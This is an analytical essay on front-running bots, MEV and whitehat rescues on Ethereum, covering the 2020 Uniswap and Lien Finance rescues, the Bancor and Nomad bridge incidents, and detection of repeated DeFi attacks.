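# Races between automated attackers and rescuers on public blockchains, and what they imply for AI agents

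## How a public blockchain turns a rescue into a race

A blockchain is a ledger of accounts and balances that many independently run computers maintain together. On a public, or "permissionless", blockchain, anyone can read the ledger, run one of the computers or send a transaction without giving a name or asking for approval. Bitcoin, the oldest, mostly records payments. Ethereum, which started in 2015, also stores smart contracts, which are programs that hold assets and move them by fixed rules. Developers have used smart contracts to build exchanges, lending markets and other financial services that work without a bank or broker. These services are usually called decentralized finance, or DeFi.

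Some smart contracts have bugs that let outsiders withdraw money that isn't theirs. Such a bug can be used by a thief or by a whitehat, a volunteer who wants to move the money to safety and return it to its owners. Other people run bots that copy any profitable transaction, whether or not they know about the bug. They are all after the same balance, and the first transaction to execute gets it. These races have happened in public since at least 2020, with software making many of the moves, so they offer some evidence of how automated agents behave where nobody can undo a mistake.

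### From signature to block

When a user wants to withdraw money from a smart contract, her wallet software writes a transaction that names the contract, the action and the fee she will pay, and she signs it with a secret key. Nobody else can see the transaction until the wallet sends it to a node, one of the network's computers, which passes it on to its neighbours, and they to theirs. Every node keeps a list of the transactions it has received that are not yet in a block. Together these lists are called the mempool, but Grieve and Seira point out that no canonical mempool exists in *The Key Neutrality of Baselayer Markets*, a 2025 submission from the investment firm Paradigm to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Nodes in different parts of the world record the same transactions at different times, so the network has no reliable way of telling which of two came first.

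Anyone who runs a node can read the transaction in the mempool and copy it. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) explained that they can also simulate it by running it against the current state of the ledger to see which sums would move where.

Block builders are specialist firms that assemble blocks by selecting and ordering transactions from the mempool. They also accept ready-made sequences from searchers, the traders whose bots look for profitable openings. Builders want the block that earns the most, not one ordered by arrival time, so a copy that arrives later but pays more will normally go ahead of the original. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the last steps. Competing builders send their blocks to relays, intermediaries that check them and forward only the best-paying bid to the validator whose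 turn it is to propose a block. The validator signs without seeing the contents, and the relay then releases the full block. On Ethereum, a new turn begins every 12 seconds. Someone else can still get ahead of a pending transaction until the winning builder finalizes the block.

Users can skip the mempool by sending a private transaction directly to one or more builders. The builders see the transaction in full, but in principle outsiders first see it when the block is published.

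### What "irreversible" means

When the block joins the chain, the new balances become the starting point for every later transaction. Neither the sender nor any operator can cancel a transfer, so the money comes back only if whoever now controls it signs a second one. Daian and colleagues collected messages that traders had left on a public comment page for a bot that profited from their typing errors. One trader called the transaction an obvious mistake and asked the bot to "find it in your heart to send it back".

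The newest block is a partial exception, because validators sometimes publish a block too late to collect the votes it needs, and the network then drops it. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,297 such blocks on Ethereum between January 2024 and June 2026, about one for every 700 turns to publish a block. This is little help to a victim, since the same transactions can go into a later block. Daian and colleagues feared that miners would deliberately rewrite past blocks to take money that had gone to others, which is called a "time-bandit attack". Some token issuers and chain operators can also freeze or halt transfers, if they act before the money has moved on.

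### One flaw, open to everyone at once

A smart contract checks only the conditions that its developers wrote into it. If they forgot one, the contract pays anyone who sends the right request, whether thief or whitehat. An ordinary company could take its server offline and repair the fault privately. A smart contract's code is on the public ledger, strangers can call it at any hour, and the developers may have kept no power to pause or change it. If they kept that power, using it is the obvious defence. If they didn't, often the only way to protect the money is to withdraw it through the same flaw. The rescue then takes much the same form as a theft, and differs in where the money ends up and what the person intends to do with it.

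So a whitehat who broadcasts a rescue in the ordinary way also publishes a working copy of the attack while others still have time to use it. One of the 2020 rescues failed this way.

Such a copyist's profit is a form of MEV, or maximal extractable value, which is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. Daian and colleagues coined the term as "miner extractable value" because miners then chose the order. Validators replaced miners on Ethereum in 2022, and "miner" became "maximal". Much MEV has nothing to do with bugs. A searcher might buy a token on one exchange and sell it for more on another, repay a loan at risk of default in return for discounted collateral, or "sandwich" a large purchase by buying just before it and selling just after.

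Front-running means getting one's own transaction executed ahead of a pending one to profit from it. In the form that matters most for rescues, the front-runner sends the same transaction with a higher fee. ESMA's *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), a study by the EU's securities regulator, lists this as a "displacement" attack. A generalized front-runner is a bot that tries this on any pending transaction it sees. According to the Ethereum project's reference page, *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, the bot copies a pending transaction, makes its own owner the payee, checks by simulation that the result is profitable, and outbids the original. This works without anyone identifying the transaction's purpose, so it applies equally to an arbitrage, a theft or a rescue, each of which increases someone's balance.

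### How bots bid for position in 2018

Daian and colleagues collected nine months of bidding data by running modified Ethereum nodes, because the ledger doesn't record bids that bots replace before a block closes. They found that bots were competing in an auction nobody had designed. A bot would reissue its transaction with a higher fee, a rival would raise its own, and so on until a miner closed the block. The researchers named this a priority gas auction. Gas is Ethereum's measure of the computing work that a fee pays for.

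One such auction, on November 15, 2018, began when someone, probably through a typing error, offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate. Whoever filled the offer stood to gain about 0.79 ether, then worth $267. Two bots competed for it, one bidding 42 times in 13.4 seconds and the other 43 times in 12.1 seconds. The opening bid was about 25 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas. The winning bid, submitted after 4.9 seconds, was about 134 gwei and cost the winner some $5. The loser's transaction failed but still went into the block, and its owner paid roughly $1.50. The bids kept rising after that, presumably because the bots had not yet received the block. The winner's last bid was 7,716 gwei, which at the same gas use would have cost 0.87 ether, more than the prize.

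A single bot took most opportunities uncontested, and across 138,948 trades the median winner kept 65% of the revenue. Even in contested auctions, winners kept most of the revenue on average, which made Daian and colleagues suspect that the bots were tacitly cooperating at the miners' expense.

### The move to private auctions

On Ethereum, that market has largely disappeared. Grieve and Seira write that the bidding wars of 2020 often drove fees to hundreds of gwei and stalled ordinary users' transactions. Flashbots, a research and software group founded that year, then built a channel that let searchers submit sealed bids outside the public mempool, and much of the competition moved there. Block builders took over the ordering of transactions after 2022. Zhang and colleagues report that over 92.5% of Ethereum blocks came through builder auctions as of December 2025, and that two builders,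 Titan and Beaverbuild, had 87.7% of the market in September 2024. *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?* (2025) found that transactions seen by only one builder were a minority of those on the chain but brought in between 77.2% and 84% of the fees in winning blocks.

Some networks built on top of Ethereum still use bidding by fee. In July 2025 one of them, Base, split each two-second auction into ten 200-millisecond auctions. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) estimates that the change cut searchers' fees by 0.187 gwei, or 59% of their earlier average. Where many bots competed for the same opportunity, the competitive part of the winning fee grew roughly in proportion to the length of the auction. If that carries over to rescues, a rescue becomes more expensive the longer it is in public view.

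The private route is therefore the natural choice for a rescuer, and it seems to protect fairly well but not completely. Heimbach and colleagues searched for sandwich attacks on Ethereum transactions that had never entered the mempool. They found 30,607 in three years, about 28 a day, all by seven bots that probably have one owner. No builder stood out as the source of the leaks. Order-flow auctions seem a more likely source. These services show private transactions to searchers, who can trade right behind them and share the gain, and 62.7% of the victim transactions appeared in the records of at least one such service. Private transactions can also leak when the network drops a block containing them, because publishing a block reveals everything in it. *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?* reports 12 more transactions that stayed with one builder for several rounds and then appeared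 in the public mempool. A rescuer in that position would lose both time and secrecy. The sandwich figures concern trades, not rescues, but a private rescue has to trust the same intermediaries.

### What the bidding costs the owner

To see where the money goes, suppose a flawed contract holds 100 units. A rescuer sends a transaction to withdraw them, offering a fee of 1 and intending to return the rest. Two bots copy the transaction. A bot's owner profits from any winning fee bid below 100, but suppose each bot stops at 90 to keep at least 10. All three can see and respond to one another's bids, and for simplicity, only the winner pays.

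| What happens | Winning bid | Winner holds | Owner gets back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody copies the rescue | 1 | Rescuer, 99 | 99 |
| The block closes early, with the rescuer ahead | 20 | Rescuer, 80 | 80 |
| The rescuer outbids both bots to the end | 91 | Rescuer, 9 | 9 |
| The rescuer stops at 50 and the bots bid on against each other | 90 | Bot, 10 | 0, or 10 if the bot's owner returns it |

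The winning bid goes to the builder and the validator. In the third row, the rescuer wins the race, but the owner still loses 91 units. A second bot matters because the two bots can bid the price up to 90 even if the rescuer doesn't bid, as the last row shows. Even a bot owner who wants to return the money then has only 10 units left to give back.

Real auctions often stop far short of this. The winner in November 2018 paid about 2% of the prize. But a bid of 90 is plausible, since searchers hand over 90% or more in the most competitive trades, according to both ESMA and the Ethereum reference page. Heimbach and colleagues' dropped blocks come close to a natural experiment on how competition affects fees. Some of the private trades in those blocks later appeared in the public mempool, where every bot could find them, and fees then took 76% of the attackers' gross profit. Others were visible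 only in the dropped block, which few bots were watching, and there fees took 11%. The median attack netted one cent when the trade had appeared in the mempool and $37 when it hadn't. The gap is large, though the trades may have differed in other ways and the figures cover a little under half of the attacks.

### Economically rational, or a tax on users

In Paradigm's submission, Grieve and Seira defend MEV as "economically rational". They argue that block space is scarce and has to be allocated somehow, and that an auction gives it to whoever values it most. They add that arbitrage brings prices into line and quick liquidations keep lending markets solvent. In their view, processing transactions in order of arrival would require one central node to keep the time, and everyone would then try to put their machines near it. They concede that front-running and sandwiches can leave traders with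 worse prices, but expect private channels and rebates to deal with this better than regulators could. Paradigm discloses in the submission that Flashbots is one of its portfolio companies, which gives it a stake in the answer.

ESMA, the EU's securities authority, concludes that MEV extractors profit at users' expense, often without disclosure, and that countermeasures have so far failed to solve the problem, though it grants that MEV can correct some inefficiencies in DeFi. EBA and ESMA (2025), a joint publication with the EU's banking authority, gives estimates of $1.1 billion to $3 billion in MEV profits on Ethereum since 2020. Critics call MEV "an unfair tax on users", according to CoinMarketCap's *EU Weighs if Blockchain MEV Is Market Abuse*. NewsBTC's *Ethereum Foundation Executive Says MEV Is Becoming Crypto's Next Cypherpunk Fight* (2026) reported that Bastian Aue of the Ethereum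 Foundation had taken up the fight against "toxic" kinds of MEV.

Paradigm's argument is strongest for trades that have a useful effect. In its example, a searcher pays $900 in fees to win a $1,000 arbitrage, and prices across exchanges move closer together. When a searcher copies a rescue, the $1,000 is somebody's deposit, so the $900 comes out of the depositor's money and no price improves. A withdrawal that exploits a flaw in a contract is also valid in this sense, so depositors are not protected by the rule Grieve and Seira cite as reassurance, that all transactions still have to be valid and "no one is stealing funds".

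## Two rescues in 2020, one lost to a bot and one hidden from the bots

In the summer of 2020, generalized front-runners were still something of a rumour, even among people who worked on Ethereum's security. That August, people trying to recover about $12,000 seem to have lost it to one. Three weeks later, another group had to move $9.6 million out of a flawed contract. They had read the account of the first attempt, and one of them had taken part in it. They took great care to keep their own rescue out of the mempool.

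### Twelve thousand dollars in the wrong place

Uniswap is an exchange run by smart contracts. People deposit pairs of tokens into shared pools for others to trade against, and receive "liquidity tokens" as a receipt for their share. *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*, a Paradigm post dated August 28 (Robinson and Konstantopoulos, 2020), recounts an incident that began one Wednesday, when a user asked in Uniswap's support chat whether liquidity tokens sent by mistake to the pool's own contract could be recovered. Dan Robinson, a researcher at Paradigm, which had invested in Uniswap, assumed they were gone for good. Late that night, he realized that the pool would pay out on the tokens to whoever asked first. They were worth around $12,000 and had been sitting there for about eight hours.

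In an interview with Bell for the podcast episode *Smart Contract Rescue*, Robinson later compared them to change left in a vending machine. Someone might even take the money by accident, because the next depositor to make an ordinary withdrawal from the pool would receive it as well. So he was in a hurry. But he had heard about generalized front-runners from Phil Daian, the first author of *Flash Boys 2.0*, and if they existed, his own request would show them where the money was.

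He had never seen one of these bots at work, and he told Bell that he felt a little silly asking about them in a chat group of about 500 Ethereum security people. Some members didn't believe the bots existed. He recruited the two who told him to worry. Georgios Konstantopoulos, a colleague at Paradigm, and Alberto Cuesta Cañada, an engineer at another company Paradigm had invested in, were in European time zones and did most of the programming.

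Nobody on the team knew a miner who could put the withdrawal directly into a block, so it had to go through the mempool. To disguise it, the team split it into two transactions, neither of which would do anything on its own, and planned to get both into the same block. Robinson hoped the bots tested each pending transaction separately against the current state of the ledger and so would find nothing worth copying. If they ran the pending transactions together, as a miner would, he expected to be "toast".

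The plan broke down because Infura, a service that runs Ethereum nodes for other people's software, kept rejecting the team's second transaction. Infura screens out transactions that look certain to fail, which is reasonable protection for most users, and this one looked certain to fail until the first had executed. After several attempts and resets, the team let the second transaction slip into a later block. Robinson and Konstantopoulos write that "the time pressure got to us, and we got sloppy". By then the first had executed, so anyone who simulated the second could see it taking money out of the pool. Within seconds somebody had made the same withdrawal and collected the tokens. The team's transaction also went into a block, but it failed because nothing was left.

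Nobody identified who took the money, but the timing strongly suggests a bot. The money had been in public view for eight hours without anyone taking it, then was gone within seconds of a transaction pointing to it. The episode is weaker evidence about the disguise, because the team never got to try it in full. Robinson and Konstantopoulos thought they could probably have got both transactions into one block with more work on their scripts or a node of their own, and that knowing a miner would have been better still. It is unknown whether getting both into one block would have fooled the bot.

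### A flaw in Lien Finance and no one to tell

*Escaping the Dark Forest*, by the security researcher known as samczsun, recounts the next rescue in the words of several participants. samczsun, who dates it to September 15, 2020, was about to stop for the night but decided to look at a few more smart contracts. One held over 25,000 ether, then worth about $9.6 million. It paid out ether in exchange for certain tokens, and a flaw let anyone create those tokens for free and trade them for all the ether.

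The contract belonged to Lien Finance, a DeFi project whose developers were anonymous. The only way to reach them was through a public chat channel, and samczsun could not tell whether its administrators were the developers or just early fans. A message to the wrong person could reveal the flaw.

Lien's website named two firms that had audited the code, ConsenSys Diligence and CertiK, and both must have dealt with the developers. samczsun's contact at Diligence didn't answer and was probably asleep, so samczsun asked in a security chat group if anyone from the firm was around. Alex Wade, who had just gone to bed, responded and found an old chat channel and an email address for Lien. samczsun didn't want to put the details in writing, so they went through the code on a video call.

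The Diligence audit helps explain why the rescuers had so few options. Mardlin and Eskandari (2020), in *Lien Protocol*, had warned that the system had "no apparent upgrade path" and advised Lien to keep some way of pausing it in its early days. None of the rescuers mentions a pause, so presumably Lien hadn't built one. The audit lists eleven problems, but not the one samczsun found. However, the two auditors had 20 working days between them, and Lien kept changing the code while they worked.

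### Warn the depositors or keep quiet

Wade and samczsun initially considered using the flaw themselves to get the money out, but that meant sending a transaction through the mempool, where they knew a bot had taken the money Robinson was trying to rescue. They also considered asking Lien to go public and urge its users to withdraw, but that would draw attention to the contract while the ether was still in it.

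A warning would have started a race that favored attackers, because each depositor would have had to see the message, believe it and withdraw, while an attacker could empty the contract alone. Not describing the flaw wouldn't have helped much, since samczsun had found it on a quick read and others could presumably do the same once they knew where to look.

Secrecy had its own risks. The depositors didn't know their money was in danger, so if a thief had found the flaw that night, they would have missed the chance to withdraw first. The rescuers also had to keep bringing in new people, any of whom might have leaked the flaw. Keeping quiet makes most sense when few people know about a flaw and a rescuer can move all the money at once. Where only the owners can withdraw, a public warning may be the only option. In one such warning, the Ethereum Foundation urged users of the privacy service Tornado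 Cash to withdraw their funds, according to *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026).

Looking for a third option, samczsun turned to Scott Bigelow, a researcher whom Robinson and Konstantopoulos had recommended for situations like this. Bigelow had helped with the August attempt and wanted to try again. He had since built a simple disguise that seemed to fool the bots, but he had only tested it with $200 and wouldn't risk $9.6 million on it. He had also spent months with another researcher, Tina Zhen, trying to persuade miners to accept whitehat transactions privately.

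That would mean showing the attack to a miner, so the group decided to get Lien's permission first. To find the developers, Zhen posted a casual message in two Chinese chat groups, and within half an hour four people had separately confirmed the identity of CertiK's chief technology officer. The rescuers let only one CertiK engineer, Georgios Delkos, join the call, after checking his identity by official email. Delkos helped Wade reach the Lien developers and confirm who they were. The developers agreed that an open rescue and a public warning were both too risky, and told the group to go ahead with a mining pool.

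### A private channel in two hours

A mining pool combined the computing power of many miners and shared the rewards among them, and its operator chose which transactions went into the pool's blocks. Zhen contacted Shaoping Zhang, a co-founder of SparkPool, one of the largest pools. Zhang misread "whitehat" as "whitelist" and replied that SparkPool had no such service. Zhen tried again, explaining that $10 million was at risk without saying where, and Zhang offered to help. SparkPool had been working on a feature for private transactions but had never tested it. Its developers finished the feature in two hours and then spent some time fixing bugs.

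Meanwhile, Bigelow and samczsun prepared four transactions that would create the tokens and send them to Lien's developers, who would then exchange them for the ether. This way, neither rescuer held the ether, and Bigelow avoided receiving $9.6 million of income, "even if for a moment". The extra steps were also meant to make the method harder for bots to recognize if the network dropped the block and exposed its contents. The two simulated the sequence with several tools, then sent a meaningless transaction through SparkPool's new channel. It appeared in a block without ever appearing in the mempool.

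The real transactions took about 15 blocks to go through because they had to wait for SparkPool to mine a block. SparkPool had assigned only part of its mining power to the job, which probably explains the long wait. CoinDesk, a news site, put the pool's share of Ethereum's mining power at 23% that October. If SparkPool had used all of it, the wait would have averaged between four and five blocks and reached 15 only about one time in forty.

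The group waited for a few more blocks, until a reversal seemed unlikely, and then told Lien's developers, who sent the final withdrawal. A public website listed it as pending, so this last step apparently did go through the mempool. A bot couldn't simply have copied it, since it would have needed the tokens that Lien now held. The greater risk was that the first four transactions were already on the public ledger while most of the ether was still in the contract, so anyone who understood them fast enough could in principle have used the flaw too. The rescuers saw no sign that anybody tried, and the withdrawal went through seven hours after they had started.

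### Trusting SparkPool

For those few minutes, SparkPool had a working copy of the attack, and it could have rewritten the transactions to pay itself. CoinDesk pointed out that anyone who uses such a service faces the same risk, because the pool is in a better position to front-run them than the bots are. Xin Xu, another of SparkPool's co-founders, told CoinDesk that the features were "not designed for selfish usage".

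The pool had a decent but imperfect record of handling other people's mistakes. In February 2019, a user accidentally attached a fee of 2,100 ether, then worth around $300,000, to a transaction. CoinDesk's *Mining Pool Splits $300K Ether Fee With Accidental Sender* (2019) reports that SparkPool verified the sender and agreed to split the money. In June 2020, an unknown sender spent about $5 million in fees on two transactions. SparkPool had processed one of them and decided to share the fee among its miners, according to The Block's *Ethermine and SparkPool will distribute mysterious $5 million transaction fees to miners*. Ethereum's rules let a pool keep any fee it collects, so returning half of the 2019 fee was fairly generous. But if SparkPool had split Lien's money the same way, Lien's users would have lost $4.8 million.

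Robinson was pessimistic about relying on good miners. He argued to Bell that a malicious miner earns more by working with the bots, can afford more electricity, and in time drives the benevolent one out of business. That may be right over the long run, but it leaves out the immediate suspicion SparkPool would have faced if the ether had gone missing that night. Nobody else outside the group had the transactions, and the pool was a well-known business with a co-founder on the call. The August bot's owner was anonymous and didn't have that worry.

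The rescuers also had to trust one another. samczsun could have taken the ether before telling anyone, and so could Wade once he had seen the code. A private channel would have hidden a theft just as well as a rescue, and thieves did begin using such channels.

SparkPool was the second-largest Ethereum mining pool when it closed after regulatory changes in China, according to The Block's *China-based Ethereum mining pool Sparkpool shuts down all services* (2021). Lien's developers also abandoned their project but left its contracts running. On July 24, 2026, an attacker used a different flaw to take about $542,000, according to both Revoke.cash's *Lien Finance Hack* (2026) and BlockSec's *~$39.5M Lost* (2026). The money came from people who had given Lien's trading pools permission to spend from their wallets and had never revoked that permission. A whitehat who had found this flaw first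 would have had no working team to ask for consent or to give the money to.

### How much two cases can show

| | Uniswap tokens, August 2020 | Lien Finance, September 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum at risk | About $12,000 | About $9.6 million |
| Who could see the rescue coming | Anyone watching the mempool | The group, Lien and SparkPool |
| Consent | The owner had asked publicly about recovery | Lien's developers agreed, without telling depositors |
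| Preparation | A few hours, with a plan the team couldn't carry out | Seven hours, with simulations and a live test |
| Outside party with the power to take the money | Any bot or miner that saw the transaction | SparkPool |
| Result | A bot, most likely, took everything | Lien recovered the ether |

The private channel was not the only difference between the two rescues. The sum was 800 times larger in the second, which may well be why the channel existed. SparkPool's developers rushed out an unfinished feature to save $10 million, and they probably wouldn't have done so for $12,000. The second group could also learn from the first group's mistakes. And because the Lien transactions never went through the mempool, nobody knows whether a bot could have copied them.

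The public record is also skewed, because people write up the rescues that make good stories. Robinson admitted to Bell that his attempt would have made a much worse story if it had worked. Quiet successes and failures too embarrassing to publish are probably missing.

The timing in the August case is better evidence than the contrast between the two rescues, because the tokens and the way to claim them stayed the same and only the visible transaction was new.

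But a visible rescue doesn't always fail. In June 2020, two months before Robinson's attempt, the exchange Bancor found that a flaw in its new contracts let anyone take tokens that users had permitted those contracts to move. Bancor used the flaw to move the tokens to safety, in transactions that were visible in the mempool. *Bancor Network Hack 2020* (2020), an analysis by the trading service 1inch, found that one bot began copying the withdrawals almost immediately and a second joined within about three minutes. Over nearly four hours, Bancor saved $410,194 and the bots took $135,229, roughly a quarter of the total.

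Bancor probably did better than Robinson because the money at risk was spread over many wallets. Each withdrawal was a separate race, so losing one cost only the tokens in that withdrawal. Lien's ether was all in one contract, so a single lost race could have cost nearly all of it.

The Bancor bots' owners had also left contact details. 1inch thought they might return the money, since their software couldn't distinguish a hack from an ordinary trading opportunity. The Block's *DEX protocol Bancor suffered security vulnerability, migrated $455K worth of user funds* reported that Bancor was offering them a bounty to return it. The article uses Bancor's own, higher figure for the rescue.

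## The Nomad bridge, 2022: a theft that onlookers copied

Two years after a bot apparently took the Uniswap tokens, hundreds of addresses emptied a service called Nomad in much the same way, by copying someone else's withdrawal. This time, people rather than bots seem to have done most of the copying.

Nomad ran a bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. A token can't leave the chain that records it, so the bridge locks it in a smart contract and issues a substitute on the other chain. Whoever later hands in the substitute gets the original. In *Nomad: Learnings from the Incident* (2022), a team member who posts as Odysseus blames this design for the frequent thefts from bridges. The substitutes have value only while people can redeem them, so a bridge has to hold a large stock of originals. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) points out that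 a bridge also has to trust messages about events it can't check, because one chain cannot read another.

On June 21, 2022, Nomad updated its code and accidentally broke the check on those messages. The contract would then act on any message it had not already processed, so someone who didn't understand the flaw could copy the first thief's transaction and change the recipient.

### A few hours on August 1

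Much of what is known about Nomad's side comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that Nomad wrote the new code in response to a security audit and tested it mostly with valid messages. It also alleges that, months before the theft, an engineer warned the chief executive that the company was rushing out code without proper testing. The company behind Nomad settled with the FTC in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025). It neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

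The flaw remained unfixed for almost six weeks. The security firm PeckShield estimated that on August 1 someone used it to take nearly $95 million, and that money went to more than 300 addresses in about an hour (The Block, *Nomad's $190 million bridge exploit drew hacking feeding frenzy of 300 addresses*). *The Nomad Bridge Hack* (Behnke, 2022) reports that the bridge's holdings fell from $190.7 million to $1,794 within hours.

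Nomad's own data lists 960 transactions. In *Count of Monte Crypto*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) independently checked more than 37,000 bridge transactions by matching what the bridge paid out against what it had received. They found 962 thefts, which sent money to 561 addresses. They inspected the two that Nomad had missed and confirmed that both were malicious.

PeckShield's 300 was probably an early count. Neither number shows how many people took part, since one person can use many addresses. The analysis firm Elliptic identified only about 40 exploiters, according to The Record's *'Frenzied mob' steals more than $156 million from crypto platform Nomad*.

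Nomad learned of the theft from a social media user, the FTC alleges, and its lead engineers at first debated whether the screenshots were fake. One engineer was on a plane and had to send the manager on duty snippets of code over chat. By the time they shut the bridge down, it was empty. Nomad had no switch to stop it quickly, although it had written on one of its marketing pages of the "absurdity of letting $100M exit in one transaction without any circuit breakers".

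A cap on withdrawals would have helped too. Ahmadvand and colleagues give a bound on losses for a bridge with both a cap and an emergency stop. If the bridge initially allows withdrawals of C₀, the allowance refills at a rate r, and the operators need a time Δ to notice the attack and stop it, then thieves can take at most C₀ + rΔ. With an allowance of $1 million that refills at $1 million a day, an attack stopped after one hour costs at most $1.04 million. Even if Nomad had needed five hours, the limit would have been about $1.2 million. Copiers don't raise the limit, because they draw on the same allowance as the first attacker. The bound fails if an attacker can lift the cap, and honest users would presumably have to wait whenever the allowance ran out.

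For systems that allow "irrevocable actions", the settlement (the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*) similarly requires the company to have a way to pause or limit them quickly, unless it can show that this is technically infeasible.

### Mostly people, and a few bots

*'Copycats' Stole $88M During Nomad Exploit by Copying Attacker's Code* (Malwa, CoinDesk, 2022) reports that researchers at the exchange Coinbase concluded that over 88% of the addresses probably belonged to copiers, who took $88 million between them. Adding PeckShield's $95 million for the first thief gives $183 million, close to the FTC's total of $186 million. So the first thief seems to have taken about half the money, and imitators took the rest.

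PeckShield also looked at the 41 addresses that took the most, about $152 million in total. According to a tweet quoted by CryptoSlate, they included about seven MEV bots, which took roughly $7.1 million, and six whitehats, who took $8.2 million. About a tenth of the addresses had registered public names, which a professional thief would probably avoid. Those addresses took $6.1 million.

By that count, the bots got less than 4% of the total. The count may omit smaller bots, and people and bots are hard to separate here because Elliptic found more than 200 smart contracts that people had set up to automate the theft. But those people had decided to take Nomad's money, which distinguishes their contracts from generalized front-runners such as the bots that copied a rescue at SushiSwap in 2023.

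People could probably compete because, as at Bancor, the money was taken in many separate withdrawals. Behnke counts 1,175, which works out at about $162,000 each, so there was still money to take after the news had spread.

### Thirty-three million dollars, saved or returned

Nomad recovered some of the money in stages. Whitehats returned $9 million on August 3. The next day Nomad offered a 10% bounty, and the total soon reached $22.4 million, according to The Block's *Nomad has recovered $22.4 million after hackers drained $190 million*. Nomad also promised to argue against criminal charges for ethical hackers who returned the funds, as ITPro's *Nomad happy to forgive hackers if they return 90% of $190 million* reported. It later announced receiving over $32 million from 86 addresses, according to OCCRP's *U.S. Crypto Firm Offers Hackers Bounty After Crypto Heist*. The consent order puts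 the recovered amount at about $37.5 million, valued at prices on the day of the theft, or a fifth of what had left the bridge.

The Security Alliance (SEAL), which promotes a legal framework for whitehats, keeps a public list of rescues. *Whitehat Rescues* credits "Multiple Whitehats" with saving $33 million at Nomad on August 3, 2022. This amount differs from Nomad's figures by $4.5 million, but the two are compatible because SEAL warns that its values are order-of-magnitude estimates, and later returns or different token prices could explain the gap. Only about $9 million had come back by August 3, so the $33 million probably includes money that people returned after the bounty offer.

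If so, probably not all of it was a rescue. PeckShield had identified whitehats holding $8.2 million on August 2. Most of the rest came from addresses it hadn't identified as whitehats. Some of their owners may have meant to return the money all along, but others probably got scared. Odysseus writes that people "have a sudden change of heart" when law enforcement closes in on their identity. One suspect allegedly took nearly $3 million, contacted Nomad to demand a payment and returned only a small part (Oramas, 2025, *Alleged $190 Million Nomad Bridge Hacker to Be Extradited to US*).

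The classification significantly affects the record of whitehat successes. SEAL lists 24 rescues totaling $77.7 million. Counting only $8.2 million for Nomad would cut that total by about a third.

### Was Nomad typical?

The crowd at Nomad was unusual. Among the other bridge thefts that Liu and colleagues examined, the Wormhole theft took one transaction, the Ronin theft took two, and the 2021 Poly Network theft took eighteen. At Ronin, the thief had stolen the keys that authorize withdrawals, so onlookers could see the transactions but could not repeat them with a new recipient.

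Slower repetition seems common. *GenDetect* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) analyzed confirmed attacks from two public collections, Phalcon and DeFiHackLabs, and found that over 69% closely resembled earlier ones. It counted more than 750 such repeats in three years, with losses of about $2 billion. More than 37% of first attacks had between 2 and 10 copies, some within hours and others over a year later.

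Cai and colleagues give no separate scoring rule for the 69%, but GenDetect, the detector they built, has an explicit one. It keeps only the actions that the attacker's own accounts and programs started, and labels each by its purpose, such as a swap, a transfer or a loan. It then separates actions on widely used tokens from actions on a project's own tokens. If A is the set of actions in a known attack and B the set in a new transaction, the similarity is

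1 − |A \ B| / |A|

where |A \ B| is the number of actions in A that are missing from B. Extra actions and changes of order make no difference. GenDetect computes a score for each group of tokens and raises an alert if their weighted average reaches about 0.7.

Suppose a known attack has five actions on widely used tokens and five on the project's own tokens, and a new transaction repeats four of the first group and three of the second. The scores are 0.8 and 0.6. With a weight of 0.6 on the widely used tokens, the weighted average is 0.72, which is enough for an alert.

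A high score doesn't establish where the second thief got the idea. Attacks are often alike because developers copied the same faulty code. *DeFiScreener* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects, Utopia and FFIST, that contained the same faulty function and lost money to almost identical attacks seven hours apart in July 2023. The second attacker may have studied the first theft, found the fault independently, or been the same person. Cao and colleagues argue that auditors could have used those seven hours to find and protect the second project. In one of their examples, Cai and colleagues call repeat attacks from the same address "copies", so some of the 2 to 10 copies may be repeat attacks by the same thief.

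Thefts can also look alike simply because they are thefts, without one having copied another. *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (2025) grouped 402 attack transactions by features that a smart contract can observe while it runs, and 88.3% fell into one cluster despite having different causes. Those features are much cruder than GenDetect's, so the result is only a general reason for caution about treating resemblance as evidence of copying. Ahmadvand and colleagues found that all 20 bridge thefts since 2023 that involved a faulty setup rather than a bug repeated a kind of failure seen by 2022. Many of them involved stolen keys, and an attacker can think of stealing a key without having read about Ronin.

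GenDetect's own alerts are a better test. Cai and colleagues ran it on about 3 million Ethereum transactions involving exchanges. It flagged 682 known attacks, 56 previously unreported attacks, 79 harmless transactions and 1,862 MEV transactions. They reported a false positive rate of 3%, which matches the 79 harmless transactions as a share of all alerts. Their definition of a false alarm excluded the MEV transactions, and counting them would raise the share to about 72%. Some of the MEV transactions may have been copied thefts, because the researchers filtered out MEV partly by looking at the sender's history, which could exclude a bot that usually does arbitrage but had copied an attack.

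The 69% is good evidence that attackers keep using methods that are already public, but it doesn't show how many of them learned from an earlier theft. The evidence for copying at Nomad is much stronger, because hundreds of near-identical transactions followed the first within hours.

### From 98% to 76%

GenDetect correctly classified 98% of the transactions in a benchmark of 534 attacks and 534 ordinary exchange transactions, and it caught 97% of the attacks. It caught a smaller share when Cai and colleagues tested it on a collection of incidents it had not been trained on. It detected 76% of the attacks in Phalcon after training on DeFiHackLabs, and 73% of those in DeFiHackLabs after training on Phalcon.

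Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to the complete separation between training and test incidents, and to thefts that leave little to match, such as those using a stolen key. The benchmark was probably also too easy. If most attacks repeat earlier ones, many in each test portion closely resembled attacks in the training data. A detector that works by resemblance will do well on those and worse on anything new, so the lower figures better indicate how it would perform in use.

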